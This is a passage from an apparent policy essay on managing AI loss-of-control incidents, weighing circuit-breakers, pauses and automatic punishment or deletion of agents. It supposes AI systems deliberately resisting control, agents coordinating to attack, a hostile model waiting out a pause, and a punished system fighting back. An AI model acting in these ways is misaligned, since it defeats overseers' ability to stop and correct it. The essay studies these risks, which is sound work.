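Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, and escalation for AI systems that deliberately resist control. The two are hard to tell apart when an alarm goes off. In the Hugging Face case, it would have been difficult to tell at once whether the agents had started working together by accident or had set out to attack. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* does not cover detection or verification, so it does not resolve this problem.

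Pausing the system first and investigating afterwards would suit both kinds of incident, as long as a person decides when to restart it. If it restarted automatically, a hostile model could wait out the pause. Gruetzemacher also wants a compromised circuit-breaker to disconnect the system by default. That is safer than letting a dangerous model run, but the disconnection is not evidence of guilt, just as it isn't with a dead-man trigger.

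### Punishing an innocent system

When an AI system is wrongly punished, its owner loses work and money. If the system has interests of its own, the punishment also wrongs the system. Nobody knows whether current systems have such interests, but even a small chance matters at this scale. If an owner puts the probability at 1 per cent and wrongly deletes 3,000 agents a day, the expected wrong is the same as wrongly deleting 30 agents a day that certainly have interests.

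We usually require punishment to be humane, proportionate to the offence, and based partly on what the offender understood. A fixed automatic penalty cannot allow for an agent that misread its instructions or believed it was in a test. The developer also made the agent, gave it its task and offered it no way to refuse, whereas a company that joins Ethereum accepts its rules.

Defenders of automatic punishment can answer that people certainly have interests, and that a threat that prevents an attack protects them. This is a strong argument for stopping a dangerous system, but stopping it is different from punishing it. Doctors may isolate people who test positive for a dangerous infection, knowing that some results are wrong, because isolation protects others and can end after a negative second test. Few people would accept harming those patients as a warning to others. Pausing an agent but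 preserving its memory and work resembles isolation, while deleting it to frighten other agents is much closer to harming the patients.

The threat may also fail to deter the AI systems it is meant for. A system capable of strategic reasoning could adopt a policy of ignoring threats so that nobody would gain by making them. Punishing it would then do harm without deterring it.

A false alarm could also start a conflict with no obvious stopping point, if the punished AI system treated the punishment as an attack and was powerful enough to fight back. Goldstein points out that human enemies often limit their wars by recognising borders or sparing cities and civilians. AI systems may have no territory, cities or civilians, which would make it hard for the two sides to settle on similar limits.
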